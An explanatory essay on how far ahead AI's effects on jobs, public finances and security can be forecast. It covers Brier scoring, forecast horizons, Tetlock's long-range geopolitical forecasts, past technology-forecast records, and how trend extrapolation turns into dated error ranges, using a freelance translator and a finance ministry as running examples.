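# How far ahead AI-driven change can be foreseen, and what people and states can protect against

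## What is being forecast and what is being protected

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a contract or writing a program. Informed people disagree by decades about how soon such machines will change jobs, public finances and security, and they also disagree about how large the changes will be. Forecasters have methods for narrowing the range of estimates and later checking their accuracy, while planners have other methods for choosing precautions when the range stays wide.

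Suppose a freelance translator and a finance ministry official both hear an expert say that AI may take over much office work within three to thirty years. Both have decisions to make that can't wait for a better forecast. The translator has to decide this year whether to train in medical translation, whether to accept work correcting machine translations, how large a mortgage to take on and how many months of expenses to keep in savings. A large mortgage would be reckless if the change comes in three years, but the translator may have retired if it comes in thirty. The official has to decide whether the state can keep relying so heavily on taxes on wages, and which pensions and hospital budgets to promise for decades ahead.

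Both can look up official figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* reports 73,900 jobs in the occupation in 2025, 28% of them held by self-employed people, and projects 2% growth by 2035. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites research which found that freelance translators on online marketplaces completed fewer tasks and earned less after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its conversational system, in November 2022. These marketplaces are a small part of the labour market and change unusually quickly, so the fall may be an early sign of a wider decline or may be limited to them.

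The official's figures are no easier to reconcile. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body that examines the public finances, assumes in its main long-term projection that wages keep their present share of the economy. But the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) contains a scenario in which wages fall from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075-76, and tax receipts end up nearly 4 points of GDP lower. The average effective tax rate is 46% on wages and 27% on profits, so a shift of 20 points of GDP from wages to profits reduces receipts by 20 × 0.19, or 3.8 points.

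### Four kinds of forecast

A forecast of *direction* gives only whether something will rise or fall, for example that the price of machine translation will fall. A forecast of *level* gives a quantity at a date, such as the best score on a test by December. A forecast of *timing* gives the date when a quantity will cross a threshold, and a forecast of *consequence* gives the effects on jobs, taxes or security.

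People agree far more about how capable AI will be by a given date than about when it will reach a given level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system would complete 80% of the time. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, a spread of half an hour. The median forecast for when the figure would reach eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, a spread of nine years. Three days before the survey closed in May, METR, the research group that runs the measure, credited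 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

Consequences for people's livelihoods are harder still to forecast, because they depend on prices, laws and customers' habits as well as on what machines can do, and the harm may not show up in what is measured. The number of US translators and interpreters has grown over the past decade, but Llanos-Paredes and Frey found, across 695 local labour markets, that translator employment was lower where people used Google Translate more. Frey estimates that the occupation would otherwise have added about 28,000 more jobs between 2010 and 2023. Rising employment can also hide worsening conditions, which even a perfect forecast of headcount would not reveal. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate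 AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that employees of the interpreting company LanguageLine Solutions still have their jobs but describe heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Much of the disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. *Capability* starts when a system can first do a task, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* starts when organisations build that ability into their products and routines. *Transformation* starts when the effects show up at scale in productivity, labour markets or national security. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, and economists mostly forecast transformation. So both may be right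 if a researcher predicts that by 2030 there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045.

Translation in China shows how far apart the stages can be. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a newspaper report, gives figures from Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. Machines alone deliver nearly 30% of the translation tasks that companies handle, and people edit a machine's draft in about another 40%. Despite this large-scale deployment, the number of translators, about 6.9 million, still grows by 0.9% a year, and Peng concludes that the profession will survive. But the headcount doesn't reflect fees, which have fallen. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the usual rate for written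 work is 150 to 200 yuan per thousand characters or less, down from 350 to 500 in earlier years.

How long the gaps between stages last is disputed. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, because software doesn't require rebuilding factory floors and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The warning is fair, but a count of users measures little more than the start of deployment, since many people can try a tool before any hospital has rebuilt its routines around it.

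Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Estimates of when it will arrive range from a few years to many decades. Some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answers were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap is the delay respondents expect between AI being able to do the work and being deployed to do it, and part comes from the wording of the questions, which strongly affects answers in such surveys.

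### Scoring a probability

A forecast that gives a probability can be scored, unlike one that says only that something "may" happen. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

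Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the true chance. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so overstating or understating the chance worsens the average score. The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), comes from the unpredictability of the event.

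*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Calibration is desirable, but it doesn't require insight. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who says "10%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09 on average without looking at the sky. That constant 10% is a *baseline*, a prediction that needs no insight, and a weather service in that town shows skill only if it beats 0.09. A forecast's *forecast horizon* is how far into the future it can still beat such a baseline.

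*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard in October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. Such scores are meaningful only when compared with scores on similar questions, since everyone does better on easy ones.

Forecasts of quantities also need a baseline for comparison, and the translator's own occupation provides an example. Slator, a news site for the language industry, reported the official US projection that jobs for translators and interpreters would grow from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026. A straight line between those figures gives about 79,100 for 2025. The actual count was 73,900, so the projection was about 5,200 too high. A forecast of no change from 2016 would have been 5,700 too low. The official projection got the direction right, but after nine years its level was only slightly more accurate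 than the no-change forecast. One occupation cannot show how accurate official projections are in general, but this result gives the translator a reason not to rely heavily on the 2% now projected for 2035.

### Measurable risk and deep uncertainty

Forecasters can measure the risk where they have a long record of past errors. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (October 2026) puts the chance that British inflation in 2027 exceeds 4½% at one in five, with a similar chance that it stays below 2½%. It bases both figures on the size of the OBR's past errors, and states its assumption that future errors will resemble them.

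The same economists give no probability for the halving of the wage share. They ask readers to treat their long-term scenarios as illustrations of pressure on the public finances, not as forecasts. They could hardly do otherwise, because there is no record of earlier economies in which machines took over office work. This is *deep uncertainty*, a state in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. More information does not reliably resolve it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines.

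Every decision arguably implies a probability, whether or not anyone writes it down. A ministry that leaves its tax system alone is acting as if a collapse in wages were unlikely, or at least distant. Stating the guess makes it easier to criticise, but too few forecasts of AGI have been resolved to show who is well calibrated on the subject. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to lay out scenarios, not as a single point around which to optimise. An official can reasonably use an expert's 20% to decide which scenario to study first, but it is harder to justify a budget that balances only if the 20% is accurate.

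### What there is to protect

The things at stake for the translator and the official differ in who has to protect them and how early AI can damage them.

| What is at stake | Who mainly looks after it | Earliest stage at which harm can begin | What a loss looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Household | Deployment | Clients pay for checking a machine's draft instead of for translating |
| Savings | Household | Any, since asset prices move on expectations | A pension fund falls in value just as work dries up |
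| Skills | Household | Deployment | A qualification no longer commands a fee |
| Public revenue | State | Transformation | Taxed wages shrink as a share of the economy |
| Essential services | State and private operators | Deployment | A hospital cannot work when its software fails |
| Physical and digital security | Everyone | Capability | An attacker uses a new ability before most firms have heard of it |

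When to act depends on which stage in the table a policy responds to. Sarma and colleagues argue that labour and education policy can respond to observed economic effects, which leave more time to adjust, but that security measures have to respond to capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used.

These goods may not rise and fall together. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled how automation would affect the public finances of EU member states. In their benchmark case, output rises by 12%, but the deficit still widens by nearly one percentage point of value added, because income moves from heavily taxed labour to lightly taxed capital while public services grow with demand. When they hold services fixed in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 percentage points. Automation may therefore force officials to choose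 between protecting public revenue and protecting public services.

### Preventing, absorbing, recovering

There are three ways to protect any of these things. *Prevention* stops the harm or moves its target out of the way. *Absorption* means surviving the loss, usually by drawing on a buffer, a reserve such as savings or unused borrowing capacity. *Recovery* restores the income, revenue or service afterwards.

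The same act can fall under more than one of these. 虎嗅网 profiles Anna, the owner of a small firm, who concentrated on medical translation and now charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting. Another translator in the article moved into compliance work for a drug company and kept only the better-paid translation as a sideline. Such a move is prevention if made before fees fall and recovery if made after. It fits the split market that *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes, in which the lower-value end is under threat while demand for high quality persists at the premium end. But it is a remedy for people who already have experience. The low-paid jobs on which beginners used to learn have gone, and a new entrant may have only savings and a second trade to fall back on.

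These kinds of protection also depend on forecasts in different ways. Prevention has to be working before the harm arrives, so it must take no longer to set up than the warning allows. A buffer works whenever the harm comes and whatever causes it. Savings that cover six months' spending help a translator as much during an illness as during a slump in demand for translation. The equivalent for a state is room to borrow. Britain has less of it than it once had, and the OBR expects public debt to peak at around 97% of GDP in 2028-29. The OBR also finds that acting early on the public finances costs much less than acting late, but the study behind that finding was dominated by ageing and the cost of health care, which demographers can see coming decades ahead. The case for acting early is weaker when the threat is a loss of wage taxes that may never happen, and it depends on how much the precaution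 costs if the loss does not come.

Security failures are the hardest to recover from. A hospital can restore its files from a backup, but it cannot make stolen patient records secret again, and nothing can bring back people killed by an engineered disease. Security therefore depends mostly on prevention, but the harm can begin at the capability stage, when outsiders can observe the least.

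## Scoring long-range forecasts: how accuracy falls with distance

Anyone who has old forecasts and a record of what happened can measure a forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the forecasts stay reliable. Weather forecasters do this routinely. *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure for ecologists, who rarely report their forecast horizons. The procedure works just as well for forecasts of tax receipts or translators' fees.

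The forecaster begins with questions precise enough that two strangers would agree on the answers, and answers each of them for several distances, such as one, three and five years. The next choice is a scoring rule: the Brier score for probabilities, say, or the average size of the miss for quantities. Then comes the baseline, usually the long-run average or the latest value carried forward. At each distance the forecaster's *skill* is

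skill = 1 − (average error of the forecasts ÷ average error of the baseline)

A skill of 1 means no error, 0 means a tie with the baseline, and a negative score means the baseline did better. The horizon is the distance at which skill falls to zero. Suppose a ministry's tax forecasts miss by 1% one year ahead, 3% three years ahead and 6% five years ahead, while the baseline, a guess of "the same as this year", misses by 2%, 4% and 5%. The ministry's skill is 0.5, 0.25 and −0.2, so its horizon is between three and five years.

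A forecast can beat a baseline and still be too inaccurate to use. Wesselkamp and colleagues also define an *actual* horizon, the distance at which the error exceeds what the user can tolerate. A temperature forecast that is off by 2°C is accurate enough for choosing a coat, but a farmer who relies on it may lose the crop. Their *potential* horizon is an upper limit, which modellers find by running one model many times from slightly different starting points. Once the runs differ from each other as much as the system naturally varies, the model has no predictive power left, even if it describes the system perfectly.

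When a subject changes quickly, forecasts can be useful for only a very short time ahead. *Generalizable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Data Center Server Power* (2025) describes models trained on test results for older computer servers and used to predict results for newer ones. More than two years ahead, their predictions were less accurate than simply using the average for the newer machines, though nobody could have known that average in advance.

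### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

Few researchers have scored forecasts reaching decades ahead, because they would have to wait decades for the results. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and educated generalists for forecasts reaching 25 years ahead, as a sideline to a larger project on political judgment. The last of these forecasts had come due by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the scores in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

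One set of questions was about nuclear proliferation. For each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, the forecasters estimated the chance that it would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The other set, which Tetlock posed only in 1997, had 40 questions on whether a state's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

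Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them proliferation experts. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, 11 counted as experts on proliferation and nine as experts on borders, and some people counted as both. Participants spent about a minute on each country and gave probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They had to record any probability below 0.05 as zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros.

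The table gives the average Brier scores. The baseline is a forecaster who always states the true frequency of change for the period, which no real forecaster could have known in 1988 or 1997. The values in the last column are approximate because they are calculated by applying the skill formula to these rounded scores.

| Topic | Years ahead | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts | Experts' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
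| Proliferation | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| Proliferation | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Proliferation | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Across all three distances, proliferation experts had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. Border experts had no such advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092 for non-experts. Error also grew faster with distance on borders, by about 0.005 a year, compared with 0.002 on proliferation. The baseline's error rose by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both topics, so the border questions did not simply get harder faster.

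Accuracy can fall while skill rises. The proliferation experts' error more than doubled between 5 and 25 years, yet they had no measurable skill at 5 years and a good deal at 25. Hardly anything changed in the first five years, so a forecast of almost no change was nearly unbeatable. By 25 years, enough had changed for the experts' knowledge to give them an advantage. On this evidence, the horizon for both proliferation and borders lies beyond 25 years, though the remaining advantage on borders was slim.

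The nuclear proliferation experts did well because they could distinguish the countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. At 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

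Those three countries also weaken the result, because they account for every change in the proliferation data. Tetlock and colleagues count five positive outcomes among 42 questions at 25 years, but Pakistan and North Korea each appear twice, once for 1988 and once for 1997. Their main test of the experts' advantage uses 126 combinations of question and distance, many of which are the same event seen from different years. The test therefore makes the size of the advantage look much more certain than it is.

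### Why the questions were about slow things

Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give long-range forecasters "a sporting chance". They wanted variables that change in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. Naming the American president 25 years ahead would be hopeless, and predicting that Iceland will not build a bomb would be too easy. For risks between these extremes, a forecaster is like a structural engineer assessing a house on an unstable hillside, who can't say when it will slide but can estimate how fast the risk rises with the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. A country's nuclear ambitions have similar warning signs, such as an active weapons programme, a threat to the country's survival and a lack of allies to reassure it.

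The choice was reasonable for a first test, but it limits what we can conclude about a faster-moving subject. Borders changed about twice as often as nuclear status, and expertise gave no advantage in forecasting them. In the larger project, whose questions ran for one to five years, experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Machine translation can change more in two years than the list of nuclear powers did in 25. The translator deciding on a mortgage can't assume that forecasts will hold as far ahead as the proliferation experts' did, though parts of the problem, such as the ages of the people now in the profession, do change slowly.

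### How risk accumulates

Each of Tetlock's questions asked for the chance of an event at any time within a period, and people often get the arithmetic of such chances wrong. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in a given year, the chance of a year without it is 1 − *f*. If the years are independent, the chance of *T* years without it is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so the chance that it happens at least once is

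P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63.4% chance of happening at least once in a century (1 − 0.99^100). Adding the yearly chances gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. Adding is nearly right while the total is small, since the chance over ten years is 9.6%. A more persistent mistake is to raise a short-term estimate too little for longer periods. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance over five years should, if the risk stays constant, give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who began at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this formula requires, and the proliferation experts came closest to it.

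A household can make the same mistake. If a translator's main client has a 10% chance each year of switching to machines, the translator may reasonably feel safe this year, but the chance of losing that client over ten years is 65%.

The coarse scale made matters worse. A risk of 1% a year comes to 4.9% over five years, which forecasters had to record as zero under Tetlock's instructions. Compounding that zero gives zero risk over any longer period. Tetlock and colleagues now recommend asking whether the event will ever happen and, if so, by what date it becomes 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened.

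The formula also assumes that the annual chance is known and constant. If a forecaster thinks 0% and 2% are equally likely, the average is 1% a year. But the chance over a century is half of the 86.7% that a 2% annual chance would give, or about 43%, well below the 63.4% from compounding 1%. The years are not independent for this forecaster, because each year without the event makes the 0% possibility more likely. If the annual chance is rising, as it may be for the translator while machines improve, compounding this year's figure understates the total.

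### When longer questions are easier ones

Forecasting websites have far more data, over much shorter distances. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, two sites mostly used by hobbyists. The forecasts were made between one day and ten years before the outcome. Across all forecasts, distance had almost no correlation with Brier score (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Surprisingly, questions that ran for longer received slightly more accurate forecasts, although on Metaculus the difference could easily have been chance. The expected pattern appeared only among forecasts on the same question, where later forecasts were generally better than earlier ones.

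Forecasts on longer-range questions probably score better because people ask different things about next week and the next decade. Rain in London tomorrow is harder to forecast than whether next July will be warmer there than next January, although the July question takes longer to resolve. People writing questions about next week tend to pick something in doubt, such as a close vote, while many long-running questions concern things that seldom change. Comparing accuracy across questions therefore mixes the effect of distance with the effect of topic. niplav expects accuracy to fall at still longer distances, because a system that drifts slowly for ten years may be unrecognisable after fifty.

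A follow-up for the research organisation Rethink Priorities also found better scores at longer distances, though its author called the conclusions limited. Tetlock's design compares distances better, because the same people judged the same countries at all three.

niplav also tried to calculate a horizon, here meaning the distance at which forecasts become no better than random guesses. One type of curve put it at 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. Another type, fitted to the same forecasts, gave 75 days for one site and a day or less for the other. Averaging over individual questions produced a horizon of 10^23 days, which is longer than the age of the universe. When the answer depends this heavily on the shape of the curve, the data don't contain a horizon that anyone could use.

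### What is wrong with the old record

Many people made long-range forecasts before these websites existed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser reviewed that record for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to see how far such forecasts could be trusted. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from the record, and gave seven reasons why.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. In 1967 somebody predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers later found two sources to check this against, but their figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

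Even a forecast that clearly came true may be weak evidence of skill. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and being right half the time is excellent calibration at 50% confidence but dreadful at 90%. There is rarely a baseline for comparison, so a list of easy forecasts can look like foresight. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since in most cases nobody planned to check their forecasts. Almost none of these exercises were controlled experiments, so a method may have done well because better forecasters used it or because its questions were easier.

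Muehlhauser's last reason was that past exercises may not resemble the forecasts a decision-maker needs now. Tetlock's researchers spent a long time making their questions precise, whereas grantmakers at Open Philanthropy wrote theirs quickly, often about things with no past frequency to start from. A finance ministry asking about AI is in much the same position as the grantmakers.

Muehlhauser tried to improve the record. At his request, Mullins set out to check at least 400 old forecasts for *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). She treated every forecast as a prediction that something would first happen around a certain year, which led to odd verdicts on other kinds of forecasts. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the result.

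### What became of past technology forecasts

Several researchers have scored old technology forecasts. They found hit rates from 14% to about 80%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they counted as a hit.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of eight reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, later marked the same list. He found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close, so a lenient marker could have reported a success rate of 74%.

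A much larger exercise began at the US Department of Defense, which wanted a record of past performance to compare new forecasting methods against. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Carie Mullins and her team reported in 2012 that they had extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. They considered 2,092 specific enough to assess and verified 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess, though Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random-guess baseline in this line of research.

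*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins also co-wrote, tested nine features of a forecast. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Numerical methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while forecasts drawn from experts had the highest share of events that happened at all. Timing errors went both ways about equally, so the record doesn't support a general rule that technology arrives later, or sooner, than people expect.

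Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted time. A ten-year forecast could therefore miss by three years and a twenty-year forecast by six. Even with this wider margin, only 14% of forecasts reaching 11 years or more ahead succeeded, compared with about 38% of those reaching up to ten years.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to score the forecasts from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The average score was 0.76, which looks completely different from the results above.

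The two results can be reconciled because the forecasts were scored differently. Kott and Perconti accepted a technology if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had tested and qualified a complete system, offered it for sale or put it to experimental use. Suppose a 1995 forecast said that robots would scout for armies by 2020, and the first such robot appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, but it would fail under the 30% rule, which required the event to fall within seven and a half years of 2020. Forecasters who know what is possible but not when it will happen can therefore score well on the first test and badly on the second, which fits the finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

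Neither study had a baseline like Tetlock's, so it is hard to tell how good 0.76 is. Kott and Perconti also discarded vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". They didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a profound limitation. This may be the worst gap in this literature for someone choosing protections, because a forecaster can be right in every prediction and still fail to foresee a harmful invention.

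Forecasts about computing have repeatedly been more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Military forecasts about sensing, communication and computing scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright found the same advantage for computers, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots. Albright suggested that steady improvements in computing power and cost, already visible in 1967, had made the field more predictable. If so, AI might be easier to forecast over long periods than one would expect from how fast it changes. But these are mostly forecasts of capability, and Kott and Perconti deliberately left out how widely technologies were used, so the advantage may not extend to forecasts of deployment or of translators' pay.

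### Sceptics and optimists

Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps. *Radical sceptics* hold that long-range forecasting of human affairs is futile, because small accidents compound until they outweigh whatever a forecaster knew at the start. *Moderate meliorists* expect predictability to fall with distance at very different rates in different subjects, so that some can still be usefully forecast decades ahead.

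Taken literally, the sceptics' claim is hard to reconcile with the 25-year scores. On two topics, both experts and generalists beat a baseline set with hindsight. Sceptics can reply that the questions were easy, since any newspaper reader in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden getting nuclear weapons. But the proliferation experts kept their lead over non-experts when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three countries that did go nuclear as hard cases, and again when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

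Other evidence suggests that predictability falls at different rates. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested simple statistical models on 136 economic series, most of them about 150 years long. Each model produced a range that should contain the average over the coming years 68% of the time. For variables such as growth and inflation, one simple model's ranges mostly contained the outcome 61% to 80% of the time at ten years and 53% to 78% at 25 years. At 50 years, no model was well calibrated. The ranges were also often wide, and a 25-year average hides the recessions that a finance ministry most needs to prepare for.

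Skilled forecasters may also lose accuracy more slowly with distance. Muehlhauser cites unpublished results from Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, in which ordinary forecasters were no better than chance about 375 days before a question closed, while superforecasters were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Nobody has tested whether this pattern extends to ten years, and short-range ability may not carry over. In a simulation in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable language models forecast better than less capable ones at the shortest distance but worse at the longest.

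Tetlock and colleagues propose that the camps settle the argument by placing bets before the next study. They imagine sceptics expecting expertise to have no effect beyond five years, give or take 0.1 on a standard scale, and meliorists expecting an effect of 0.20, give or take 0.15. The proliferation result of 0.40 is well above the sceptics' range and slightly above the meliorists'. On borders the effect was close to zero, as sceptics would predict. These bets can't decide anything about the present data, since Tetlock and colleagues made them up after seeing the results, but they do show that the camps disagree over how many important questions resemble proliferation and how many resemble borders, or something faster still.

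The meliorists have the stronger case on whether long-range forecasting skill exists. The sceptics' case is stronger when that skill is applied to a new and fast-moving subject, or to a disaster that has never happened. In 1997 Tetlock also asked about nuclear war. Proliferation experts put the chance of one within ten years at 5% on average and non-experts at 13%, and since no war came, the experts scored better. Had one broken out by 2007, the experts would have had the worse average Brier score on that question, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If a catastrophe occurred, a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance would receive a penalty of 4.6, and one who had given it 10% would receive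 2.3. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81, a small difference given that one forecaster took the danger seriously and the other almost ruled it out.

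## Turning a technology trend into a date with error bars

Steady improvement may be why old forecasts about computing have held up better than most. If a price has fallen by roughly the same percentage every year for decades, a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing what the next invention will be. But this gives only a single number, and a planner also needs to know how wrong it could be. Forecasters can estimate this by *hindcasting*, or applying the method only to data from before some past date and measuring how far its forecasts were from what happened later.

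### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under the older *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. A government that wants cheaper solar panels can therefore bring the price down sooner by ordering more of them if Wright's law holds, but not if Moore's law does, because the price then depends only on time.

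Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. They repeatedly fitted each formula to the early part of a record and used it to forecast the rest. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. One formula that combined the two matched past costs well, but its extra flexibility had let it fit chance variation in the past data, and it forecast so badly that they dropped it.

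The two laws performed similarly because the total output of almost every technology had grown exponentially. Suppose each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20%, and total output doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 20% every two years, as it would under Moore's law, so the data can't show which law is at work. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so one forecast doesn't independently confirm the other. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing how erratic a particular technology has been than from choosing the best formula.

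Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The high end was four times the low end in the first forecast and nearly thirty times in the second.

### A price forecast, step by step

To see how such a range comes about, suppose the price of machine-translating a long manual has fallen from $100 to $5 over six years.

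1. **Take logarithms of the prices.** Halving a price lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69, whether the price drops from $100 to $50 or from $10 to $5. A constant percentage fall therefore becomes a straight line.
2. **Estimate the drift**, the average yearly change in the logarithm. Here it is (ln 5 − ln 100) ÷ 6, or about −0.5, which is a fall of 39% a year. Only the first and last prices affect the result, so one odd price at either end can distort it.
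3. **Estimate the noise**, *K*, which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around that average. If *K* is 0.3, the price falls by between 18% and 55% in a typical year.
4. **Project forward from the latest price.** Five years of drift lower the logarithm by 2.5, which takes the price from $5 to about 41 cents.
5. **Widen the range with distance.** For a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the error in the logarithm is about

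variance = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

This formula comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which treats the logarithm of the price as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it moves by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect never fades. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a straight line, which implies that an unusually high price will soon return to the trend. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

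The first term in the brackets, *τ*, comes from the yearly shocks, which partly cancel each other. The second, *τ*²/*m*, comes from the error in the estimated drift. That error pushes the forecast the same way every year, so the second term grows faster and becomes the larger one once the forecast covers more years than the record. *m* counts yearly changes, so six changes require seven yearly prices.

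With *K* = 0.3 and *m* = 6, the variance five years ahead is 0.09 × (5 + 25/6), or 0.825. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.91. Because this is an error in the logarithm of the price, it means multiplying or dividing the price by e^0.91, or about 2.5. One standard deviation around the forecast of 41 cents runs from 17 cents to $1.02. This factor is 1.4 after one year and 4.7 after ten.

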